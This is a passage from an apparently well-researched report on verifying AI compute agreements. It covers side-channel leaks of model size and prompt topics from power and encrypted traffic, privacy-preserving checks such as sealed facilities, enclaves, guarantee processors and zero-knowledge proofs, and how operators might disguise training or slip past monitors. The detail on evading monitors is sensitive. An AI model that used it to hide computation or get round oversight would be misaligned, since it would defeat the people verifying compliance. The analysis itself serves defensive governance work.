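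The size of a model can leak without any special equipment. Memory in use, one of Rahman and Tajdari's counters, gives an upper limit on the number of parameters when added up over all the chips that serve a model. Traffic volume can give a more precise figure. Under a bandwidth cap, the verifier would see each full-speed transfer of weights into a pod, and a transfer of 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per parameter means 671 billion parameters. The transfers would also show when the operator replaced one model with another. Companies guard such facts closely enough that Lucid Computing had to estimate the size of today's largest models.

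### The topic of a prompt

Network traffic reveals the most about users. Chat services send an answer in small pieces while the model is still writing it. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because each encrypted piece is longer than the original by a fixed amount. Anyone watching the connection therefore sees a sequence of sizes and pauses that depends on the answer.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this sequence reveals a prompt's topic. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained software to find the money-laundering conversations. They then projected the results to a setting where only one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic. For 17 of the models, the software would find a fifth of the money-laundering conversations without flagging any others.

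That projection goes further than the data allow. With fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model, the test could easily miss a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, only about one flag in six would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating. A few models, including two from Amazon, also resisted the attack fairly well. But an observer could combine weak evidence from many of the same person's conversations, and a government looking for dissidents might tolerate many false alarms.

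In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct whole conversations from their traffic. Their attacker first uses the same medical or legal application as the victim and records pairs of conversations and traffic. A language model then drafts text that resembles the closest recorded conversations and fits the victim's traffic, and repeatedly revises it. On average, this recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation. They counted an attempt as successful if the text was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so the attack often yields the gist rather than the exact words. Only one of the seven common chat service deployments they examined had full defences.

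*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering 60,000 conversations with ten models. From encrypted traffic alone, the software identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as summarising or writing code, with a mean accuracy of 76.7%. This fell to 67.4%, compared with 17% for guessing, when the software had only the traffic of the answers and had not seen the prompts before.

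These figures are probably higher than an observer would achieve in practice. The software chose from a short list of known answers, the models had only about 3 to 15 billion parameters, and the researchers had already separated the traffic into single conversations. That separation matters most for verification. An eavesdropper on one user's connection can get it with almost no effort, but a meter that counts all the bytes leaving a pod combines the traffic of thousands of users. A verifier's device would pose the same threat to users only if it recorded the size and time of each packet and identified the connection it belonged to.

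### The operator's plans and activity

An operator may care less about hiding its model's layers than about hiding what its data centre is doing. A meter on the building shows this directly, including when a large run starts, how long it lasts and how often it stops. If an observer also knows that the site has 32,000 chips of the kind described earlier, they can work out that a 90-day run performs about 10^26 operations. A competitor could then guess roughly when a new model will appear and how it will compare with the last one. At a military data centre, a sudden rise in use might suggest that a military operation is being planned.

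Traffic may also reveal the kind of work being done. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by planning and exchanging results) working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, clinical reasoning and fixing software. Traffic between the agents and the model revealed the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. A single agent's traffic revealed it with 66.5% or 78% accuracy, depending on how the team was organised. All the agents used one small model on the researchers' own server, so the figures may not apply to a large commercial service.

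A verifier has to learn some of this. To check a limit on the size of training runs, it must know roughly how large the runs are. It does not need to know how many requests an intelligence agency sends at night, but a continuous power record shows both.

The table compares the conditions under which researchers measured each leak with the closest sensor proposed for verification.

| What leaks | Where researchers measured it | Readings per second | Closest proposed sensor |
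|---|---|---|---|
| Types and sizes of layers | Power cable of one chip | 47,000 | Current probe on one chip, 200,000 to 10 million readings per second |
| Types and sizes of layers | Antenna up to 6 metres away | 8 million | Antenna beside a rack |
| Individual weights | Directly above the bare chip | 20 billion | None |
| The model in use and the topic of a prompt | One user's encrypted connection | Every packet | Traffic monitor that records individual packets |
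| Load, timing and scale of runs | Not measured | – | Building meter, at least 2 readings per second; chip counters, 1 |

Tests of the proposed sensors have focused mainly on detection, so the leaks in the first four rows are inferences from similar equipment. For the last row, it is still unclear how accurately an outsider could infer facts about a business or a military unit from a power record.

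### Coarser readings

Slower sampling is the simplest remedy. It reduced the accuracy of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier by only two percentage points, but their slowest rate, 38,000 readings a second, is not far below the 47,000 that Maia and colleagues used. Maia and colleagues say a lower rate would make short events, such as small matrix multiplications, hard to capture. Longer operations might still be visible, and large models have many of them.

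A probe that sampled much more slowly might still detect training. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of a training step differ most clearly at frequencies below 200 Hz, which a sensor can capture with somewhat more than 400 readings a second. They did not test such a rate, and their figures for slower sampling come only from undisguised work. The extra rule that caught most cases of the hardest disguise would not work as designed at that rate, because it distinguishes an optimiser update from an idle chip by the share of the signal below 10,000 Hz. The obvious next experiment is to run the detector and Maia and colleagues' attack on the same recordings at a range of sampling rates, to see whether any rate is fast enough for the verifier but too slow for the attack.

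Aggregation looks more promising for large runs, because their chips share a rhythm that is clearer in the total power of many chips than in the power of one. The verifier can no longer detect small runs or tell which chips did the work, but neither matters much for enforcing a cap on very large runs.

Totals also protect users' traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues' software identified the model in a conversation 94% of the time from the detailed pattern of bursts, but only 30% of the time from the volume and direction of the traffic alone. Totals over thousands of conversations should reveal even less about any one user. A bandwidth limit would work almost as well with totals, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alerts already depend on sustained rates and hourly totals. But totals do not hide the operator's load, the start of a new run or the size of a model as it loads.

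Services can also disguise their traffic before it reaches any monitor. McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random padding, sending five tokens at a time and inserting dummy packets. On GPT-4o mini, one of the models these defences protected least, each lowered the attack's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, from about 98%. For most other models, sending tokens in groups removed most of the risk. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding. Dummy packets double or triple the traffic, but the verifier could still tell text inference from training, because text inference used only about 1% of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap.

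The most private option is a device that reports only a verdict, such as "no large training run this week", and never releases its readings. The verdict should cover a long period, because one every 30 seconds would show exactly when a run began. This hides most of the operator's activity but weakens detection. The verifier cannot compare readings from different sites unless the devices do so themselves. It also cannot recheck old readings with a better classifier, which matters because Rahman and Tajdari's detector improved greatly each time they retrained it on new disguises. If the device deletes its readings, a better classifier cannot later find a run that the first one missed.

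### Monitoring built for one rule and used for another

Even a well-designed monitor may outlast the purpose for which governments agreed to it. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) warn that tools for watching advanced chips could also serve to "unreasonably surveil individuals" who use the chips legitimately. Research on detection gives this worry some support. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works on a laptop chip as well as on data-centre chips, and they cite earlier work that used similar counters to find hidden cryptocurrency mining. A traffic monitor is more worrying, because an owner who can change its software could turn a device installed to count bytes into one that records packets and looks for people who ask about a forbidden topic.

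Reuel and colleagues reply that such tools need careful management, and that progress on them should make AI governance more robust on balance. Supporters can also point out that most proposals are narrow. Rahman and Tajdari note that governance proposals generally leave out consumer hardware, and rules on runs that need thousands of data-centre chips give a verifier no reason to monitor a student's laptop.

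Both replies depend on governments keeping their promises, and a future government could lower the threshold or extend the list of chips. A physical limit is harder to undo. The building meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated still works if it averages its readings over half a second, so its makers could build it to be unable to record anything faster. A traffic counter could likewise have no memory for storing individual packets. Both sides would inspect the design and take samples apart, so the operator could check these limits itself. Anyone who wanted a more intrusive monitor would have to install new equipment.

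## Whether content and code can be checked without the verifier seeing them

A verifier needs the content or the code to check which data an operator trained on or how it uses a model, but few operators would show either to a rival. Researchers have proposed four ways to run such checks while giving the verifier only the result. One uses a sealed facility, another uses security features in commercial chips, and a third attaches a purpose-built processor to each AI chip. The fourth uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

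Each approach has to protect the operator from theft and the verifier from a forged result. The computer that runs the check reads the operator's weights and training data, so it could leak them. It could also report "compliant" regardless of its input. Whichever party supplies the computer can prevent the failure it fears, but the other party then has little reason to trust the computer.

Harack and colleagues describe the ideal as computing that keeps an operator's work completely private while letting the operator prove that all of it followed the rules. They expect real systems to only approximate this.

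### A sealed facility

The sealed facility for checking recorded traffic releases a verdict only if the verifier's computer and the other side's computer agree on it, which protects the verifier against forgery.

Preventing theft depends on controlling every signal that enters or leaves. The verifier's list of records to check arrives through an optical fibre with a laser at the outer end and only a light detector at the inner end, so nothing can travel back. The verdict leaves through the operator's equipment, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back again. This removes any data that the verifier's computer might have hidden in the wavelength, and sending verdicts in batches removes any hidden in their timing. A glass splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the verifier's computer, which compares it with what it sent.

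Each side also has to worry that a rival tampered with its AI chips before delivery. AI chips are too complex to inspect fully, so a much simpler computer supervises each one. This computer gives the chip the inputs of the recorded computation but withholds the recorded answer, so that a sabotaged chip cannot copy it. It then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one.

Baker and colleagues split the job of guarding such a facility between the two sides. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers. The operator controls the room around them, blocks cables and radio waves, and makes sure nobody leaves with a storage device. Someone might still bribe a guard, but the operator already runs that risk in its own data centres.

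The facility could be on the operator's site, where the data would stay under the operator's control. Harack and colleagues prefer a data centre that the states build and secure together in neutral territory, perhaps with several in different countries to double-check one another. A neutral site makes it harder for the operator to seize or alter the equipment, but sensitive data has to be encrypted and sent there, and both sides must be sure that the facility deletes it afterwards.

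The checks need little computing power because they cover only samples. By the earlier estimate, about 23 chips on each side could check a data centre with 100,000 chips. Securing the facility that runs the checks is harder. Harack and colleagues say that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and that reaching that standard will take years. A facility of a few racks is easier to guard than a whole data centre, but its contents are more sensitive and even a small leak could matter.

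Harack and colleagues warn that computations using outside tools, such as the internet, may pose problems that verification cannot solve.

### Confidential computing on commercial chips

Many commercial processors already have a protected area, or enclave, whose memory the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read. Using one to process secret data is called confidential computing. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for each chip's key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

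To run a check, both sides read and approve a program. The chip loads the program and signs a hash of it. Each side compares this hash with that of the approved version before sending its encrypted data. The operator can then send a model and the verifier can send a set of secret tests, without either seeing what the other sent. The chip signs the result at the end. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools.

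This approach is the closest of the four to everyday use, and its overhead is small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of less than 7% for inference with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero with a 70-billion-parameter one.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that an enclave does not by itself restrict what the program inside it sends over the network or writes to disk. A signed hash shows which program is running, but the operator still has to check that program for ways it could leak data.

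Rival states have a more basic objection, because both would have to trust the manufacturer. Suppose China wanted to verify an American operator that uses NVIDIA chips. If the US government could obtain the keys NVIDIA uses for its certificates, it could make a forged verdict look genuine. A Chinese operator using the same chips would worry that a hidden feature might pass its data to the United States. Neither side could settle the matter by inspecting the chips. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the full structure of a finished advanced chip, and any techniques that might come close would destroy the chip.

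Even an honest manufacturer may not have designed its chips for this use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that chip makers have kept overhead low by giving up resistance to physical attacks. That is reasonable when a cloud company guards the building and wants to reassure its customers, but in treaty verification the operator owns the building and may be the attacker. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from the chip even when confidential computing is on.

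Such features also have a mixed record against cheaper attacks. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that if an encryption method built into a chip becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the chip.

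Confidential computing therefore suits a national regulator better than a rival state. A regulator can inspect the building and prosecute a company that tampers with its chips, and it may already trust the manufacturer.

### Guarantee processors

Petrie and colleagues want people to be able to trust a design that everyone can inspect instead of having to trust a manufacturer. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, put each AI chip, or a small group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all data and instructions that pass between them.

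The guarantee processor checks claims about the chip's work and signs the results. Processors on different chips can combine their results, so an operator could prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing its exact size. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a circuit erases the secrets inside, including the signing key. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

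A guarantee processor can also enforce rules, for example by blocking a training run above the limit. States could require regular software updates, perhaps every three months, and the processor would stop the chip if its owner failed to install one. A rival that controlled the updates could then shut down a country's AI chips, which adds a third fear to those of theft and forgery. Petrie and colleagues suggest either requiring the signatures of several major states for any change to the rules, or limiting the processor to verification.

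Both sides would have to trust the published design, the factories that make the parts and the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues propose that experts from each side review every design decision, take random samples apart to compare them with the design, and monitor production. The enclosure must also resist tampering by a state that has the device in its own building for years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop of security and AI researchers, lists protection against tampering by states as an open problem.

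Estimates of how long this would take vary with the design. Petrie and colleagues expect strong physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years. They would start with weaker versions that combine existing confidential computing with custom network cards, ordinary locks, seals and cameras. Harack and colleagues think simpler devices placed outside the AI chip might take only several months of focused work, partly because older factories could make them. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) estimates six to ten years for the full cycle for custom verification chips, including certification and installation across whole clusters. The paper argues for a rival approach, but its figure includes deployment, which the shorter estimates may not.

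### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a known computation on secret data gave a stated result. The operator turns the computation into a large set of equations and produces a short proof that it has a solution to them. The verifier can check the proof quickly but learns nothing about the secret data beyond what the result implies. An operator has a negligible chance of producing a proof of a false statement that passes the check, even if it controls all the hardware.

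The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more work than the computation itself. The table uses figures collected by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues and by *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| What the proof covers | Parameters | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Training of a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour of preparation |
| One training step of an image classifier | 10 million | 15 minutes |
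| One step of light fine-tuning of a language model | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
| One forward pass of a language model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| A finished language model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds, added up from tests of separate operations |

Proving a whole training run this way is not feasible. At 15 minutes a step, proving 100,000 training steps of the image classifier would take nearly three years, and Llama 3.1 has about 40,000 times as many parameters. The light fine-tuning result looks better, but that method changes only a small set of added parameters.

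Proofs about inference are already fast enough for spot checks of mid-sized models. One chip can produce a proof in 15 minutes, or 96 a day, so 34 chips could cover the 3,200 daily checks in the earlier sampling example.

Liang and colleagues test only the finished model, which avoids the computation needed to prove how it was trained. The operator first commits to the model's weights. The verifier then chooses some test texts, and the operator proves how well the committed model predicts them. Because the weights are already fixed, the operator cannot train the model on the test texts after seeing them. The verifier can check the proof in under half a second.

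The 131 seconds excludes the commitment, which takes about half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model but only has to be made once. Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately, on artificial data, and did not time a complete proof. The method can support a rule about what a model can do, but it cannot enforce a cap on training because it does not show how much computation went into the model or which data the operator used. The verifier also has to know the model's design.

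#### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue in a June 2026 paper that proofs of frontier training are possible if the verifier checks samples instead of the whole run. They cite an estimate, reported by Baker and colleagues, that existing methods would add an overhead of about 500,000 times the training itself. They have not yet demonstrated their own approach, but aim to do so within about 36 months of the paper, with an overhead of 2–10% at the scale of Llama 3.1.

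Their protocol has three stages:

1. Before training, the operator publishes hashes that commit it to a dataset, starting weights and a description of one complete training step. The description stays private.
2. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers.
3. The verifier picks a step and some random entries in its results. The operator repeats the step on its own chips and proves that the chosen entries match the hashes and follow from correct arithmetic.

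A check of 4,605 random entries has only about a 10^−20 chance of missing an error that affects 1% of all entries. But if one entry in a million is wrong, the same check has less than a 0.5% chance of finding it. As with other sampling methods, this weakness matters much less for a cap on computation than for a rule against small hidden changes.

Earlier systems prove a slightly different computation from the one the chip performed. Proofs need exact arithmetic, so these systems convert a model's numbers to integers, whereas AI chips use floating-point numbers and round after each operation. The difference is acceptable for inference, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want any proof that a chip carried out a particular training run to reproduce the chip's rounding.

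They consider proving the backward pass the riskiest part of the plan and say nobody has done it for a model with at least a million parameters. But the image classifier in the table has ten times that many, and its proof includes the backward pass, so their statement makes sense only if it refers to proofs of a chip's actual floating-point arithmetic.

Most of the 2–10% overhead comes from making training exactly repeatable. That overhead was 1.6–8.2% in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, and the estimate uses the same range for a model nearly 60 times larger. The estimate also leaves out a common arrangement in which several chips share the work of each layer. With current software, making the communication between those chips repeatable would reduce its bandwidth by 64–89%, so replacement software would have to be written. The first version also doesn't cover models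 that use only some of their parameters for each token, or runs spread over several data centres.

This approach still needs some trusted hardware, because without the taps an operator could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. A proof about one run, like a training record, does not rule out a second, undeclared run.

### Shared chips or separate ones

| Approach | What both sides must trust | Overhead | Readiness |
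|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed facility | Simple optical parts and physical guarding; each side also trusts its own computers | About 23 chips on each side for a site of 100,000, plus guards | Design; adequate security may take years |
| Confidential computing | The chip maker and its keys | Under 7% for inference in one test | On sale, but weak against an owner with physical access |
| Guarantee processors | A shared design, its factories and the enclosure | Unknown | Months for simple devices, years for the full design |
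| Zero-knowledge proofs | Published mathematics and software, plus network taps for training | Minutes per forward pass; target of 2–10% for training | Works for inference with mid-sized models; frontier training is a target for 2029 |

Nuclear arms control has long used equipment that both sides must trust. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts built a detector that told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Harack and colleagues note that American and Soviet technical teams worked together on nuclear verification, and suggest that rivals could develop AI verification equipment together too.

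But the missile detector only had to check one fact about a physical object. Checking AI work requires computers that can run a large model, and trust in computers has been much harder to establish. Nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides would trust with secret data, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. They still have no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no hidden weakness.

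Researchers disagree about whether to pursue trusted chips. Petrie and colleagues want work on them to begin now, because it will take years and even an imperfect version could add some confidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes doing without them. It cites a 2026 survey which concluded that no single way of verifying a chip's design and manufacture is good enough against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could hide a flaw in a component from another supplier, alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or swap one piece of silicon for another inside the package.

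Proposals differ on how simple the shared equipment can be. A glass splitter has no logic in which to hide anything. A guarantee processor needs enough computing power to interpret an AI chip's work, which leaves far more room for a hidden flaw. Harack and colleagues take a middle position, proposing simple verification chips that both sides make together in older factories and keep outside the AI chip.

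The choice of equipment also depends on what an agreement needs it to do. A sealed facility can find a violation afterwards but cannot prevent one. If states want to block forbidden runs, or let another country use a powerful model without being able to copy it, they need trusted hardware next to the AI chips. For checking declared work, the case for separate computers seems stronger for now, because it does not depend on solving a problem that nuclear researchers have failed to solve. Each side still needs computers that it trusts, which is difficult for a country that buys its chips from a rival. The simple supervising computer is meant to reduce that dependence.

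### What a verdict discloses

Even if nothing else leaks, the verifier learns something from each verdict. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but a verifier who chooses the questions can learn a lot from a few answers. Suppose the verifier knows that a training run used between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, and can ask whether the run exceeded any threshold the verifier picks. Each answer can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, so ten answers would reveal the run's size to within about 0.7%. An agreement that lets the verifier ask only whether the run exceeded 10^26 operations reveals much less.

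Tests on a model raise the same problem. Liang and colleagues' method can measure how well a model predicts a particular text, and an unusually good score suggests that the text was in the model's training data. A verifier could use this to check a ban on certain data. A hostile verifier could also use it to find out whether a rival's military had trained a model on a certain document, because the proof would hide the model's weights but not the score.

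Harack and colleagues describe a similar risk when both sides put secrets into a check. To search for hidden data centres, a check might compare the verifier's own estimates of a country's power grid with the operator's confidential declaration. If the verifier chose its estimates carefully, the results could reveal where the largest users of power are. The operator might also learn how much the verifier's intelligence services already know.

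Baker and colleagues suggest limiting both the tests and their results. A test might be allowed to run a model but not to read individual weights, and it might return only "pass" or "fail". The operator could also inspect every test in advance, but that would let it prepare its model to pass. Harack and colleagues propose letting both sides inspect the checking software while keeping only the test questions secret. The operator would then know what kind of information a test can return, but not the exact questions.

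Verdicts carry too little data to leak a model's weights. If a facility returned 3,200 separate verdicts a day, at one bit each, they could carry at most 400 bytes, and leaking 140 gigabytes of weights at that rate would take almost a million years. Short secrets are at greater risk, since 400 bytes is enough for twelve 256-bit encryption keys or a brief description of a new training method.

The operator's own computers make this kind of theft harder, because they repeat each check and would expose a false verdict. But the verifier can see when the results disagree, so its computer could send a signal by causing a disagreement and passing it off as a malfunction. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance how many faults are acceptable. If the verifier learns which check failed, a single fault can convey almost 12 bits, because it identifies one check out of 3,200. Reporting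 only the number of faults each day would prevent most of this extra leakage, but it would also give investigators less evidence when a fault is genuine.

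## Training that does not resemble a large pre-training run

Researchers have tested most detectors on one kind of training, in which many chips work in sync to update a whole model. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, usually works this way. But developers increasingly improve their models in later stages that look different from the outside.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, compares models by their pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Kaplan attributes gains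 like those from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, which barely changes the loss.

### Reinforcement learning

*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common version of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers to each prompt and software compares their rewards. The training chips then adjust the weights to make the higher-reward answers more likely and send the new weights to the chips that generate the next batch of answers.

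According to *SortedRL* (2026), writing the answers is inference, and memory speed limits it, as in most systems that serve users. A power sensor on one of these chips would therefore record much the same pattern as a sensor on a chip serving users.

The share of training time spent generating answers depends heavily on their length. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on requests modelled on real traffic. Generating answers took 49% of the time, or 58% when they lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 tokens or more.

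*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports power readings from a system where some chips generated answers and others did the training. The generating chips drew about 600 watts each. The training chips averaged 130–220 watts because they spent about 75% of their time waiting for answers. In the final run, the generating chips used 79,537 chip-hours and the training chips used 35,605. Excluding the time spent waiting, training computation took about 8% of all chip-hours.

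This affects a building meter more than chip counters. In that run, the training chips drew only about 12% of the power, whereas the main job in Kimpson and colleagues' simulated data centre takes 90% of the AI computing power. A verifier who reads the counters on every chip would still find nearly a third of them doing forward passes, backward passes and optimiser updates in bursts, though it is an open question whether a classifier would catch those bursts. Because fewer chips do the training, a verifier who samples chips needs a larger sample.

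Reinforcement learning may also have its own cycle of power use. In the simplest set-up, training cannot start until the longest answer in a batch is finished, and *History Rhymes* found that the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the writing phase. Power use should therefore fall towards the end of each batch and rise again when the next one begins. *SortedRL* cites 15–20 minutes for one writing phase with a 32-billion-parameter model, which makes this cycle about 300 times as long as the longest one Kimpson and colleagues' tracker looks for. A detector would need hours of readings, and the cycle would be harder to see if the operator let writing and training overlap.

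Energy saving could make the phases of reinforcement learning easier to tell apart. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* sets separate clock speeds for generating text and for training, and clock speed is one of the counters that Rahman and Tajdari read. A chip that alternates between the two jobs would then change speed regularly, while a chip that only serves users has less reason to.

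Traffic limits still work against reinforcement learning if the run is spread over several groups of chips. The new weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. At Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap of 1 megabyte a second, sending them takes about 18 hours, so an update that normally takes 15–20 minutes becomes roughly 60 times slower. At Lucid Computing's cap of 125 megabytes a second, sending them takes less than nine minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exempting incoming data, but that exemption would also need a limit on how often weights change, because the chips that generate text mostly receive weights and send back text.

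A verifier could also compare how busy the chips are with how much text leaves the site, since answers to customers must leave but answers generated for training can stay inside. If the chips were generating text at full speed and little of it left, the operator would need to explain why. The comparison is only a rough guide, because a model's hidden reasoning and the operator's own internal use also produce text that stays on site.

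A verifier that can read traffic content can test whether the declared model wrote an answer. A model in reinforcement learning changes with every update, so its later answers should increasingly fail that test. But taps at the network boundary miss answers that stay inside it, so the verifier would need taps deeper in the network. Training records can cover the whole process if they include the answers and their rewards. The verifier could then check a sample of answers in a single pass and replay the updates that followed.

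### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller amount of data. If it updates every weight, it leaves traces similar to those of pre-training. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, fine-tuning has a slower rhythm than training and deeper drops in power. Fine-tuning is harder to detect mainly because the jobs are small, and a larger job in the same building can hide them.

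Light fine-tuning trains only a small adapter and leaves the original weights frozen. For a square matrix with d rows, the usual adapter consists of two thin matrices with d × r numbers each, where r might be 16. If d is 8,192, the developer trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million, or 0.4% as many.

Most of the differences between training and inference shrink as a result. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the minimum memory for training falls from 840 gigabytes to about 143, just above the 140 that inference needs. A full set of gradients falls from 140 gigabytes to about half a gigabyte, and a job that fits in one server sends none of it over the network. The chips can skip the gradients of the frozen weights, so a step takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass instead of three times. The optimiser update, which Gargiulo and Kulp found most distinctive, changes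 only 0.4% as many weights.

The backward pass is probably the best remaining clue for a verifier without access to content. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43% of disguised adapter training when the evader knew how the classifier worked. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), an open dataset, could help improve on this. It contains power readings from individual chips, taken every tenth of a second during inference and several methods of fine-tuning. It is meant for grid planners, but researchers could use it to test how well slow power readings distinguish adapter training from serving.

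Failing to detect an adapter matters much less for enforcing a cap on large training runs than for enforcing rules on what a model may do. Re-running recorded answers should expose an adapter that affects many of them. An adapter that changes only a few rare answers would go undetected unless the verifier happened to check one of them. Enforcing a rule against such changes therefore requires training records and a way to find training that the operator left out of them.

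### How quickly a fixed threshold loses its meaning

A full pre-training run is also harder to find when it needs fewer chips. According to Faisal, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would not have covered them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale for 179 models, and related capability C to training operations F:

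C = k ln F + b.

Here k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, and Δb at 0.297 a year from frontier models. With these values, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 6 a year.

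The uncertainty is large and comes mostly from k. Using one Llama family at a time gives factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. For the models with the best algorithms at each date, rather than the most capable models, the central estimate is 9.

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that once took a run at the threshold takes a tenth as much after ln 10/ln g years. That is about 15 months when g is 6, 13 months when it is 9, and 7 months when it is 50. The table applies the central estimate to a threshold of 10^26. Its last column gives the number of random checks needed for a 96% chance of hitting a chip used in the run, assuming the operator has a million H100s.

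| Years after setting the threshold | Operations for the same capability | H100s for a 90-day run | Random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,300 | 600 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 880 | 3,700 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 22,000 |

After about eight months, the run would fit on 10,000 chips, roughly the size of the smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to detect reliably. After about three years, it would fit in one of Scher and Thiergart's pods of 128 chips, so a limit on traffic between pods would no longer slow it. Compute accounting would become impractical sooner, because after two years the operator would have to account for more than 99.9% of its chip-hours to rule the run out.

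The later rows are probably too pessimistic for the verifier. Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms help small runs as much as large ones, and say they lack the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations do little at small scale and become more useful as runs grow. Part of the progress measured at the frontier would then not carry over to a run on 150 chips. However, Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs, so their estimate may understate what a small run can achieve when a strong model is available.

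Regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but they get conflicting advice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and review it regularly, because frontier runs have grown so fast. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to a statement reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because the company trains more efficiently.

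David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25 threshold is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure weakens the first objection, because most of the 2026 Claude models are below 10^25 or within a factor of ten of it. The concern about cost is more serious, though restricting the rule to large developers would address much of it. In any case, at a factor of 6 a year, lowering the threshold once from 10^26 to 10^25 gains only about 15 months.

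### Rules on AI research

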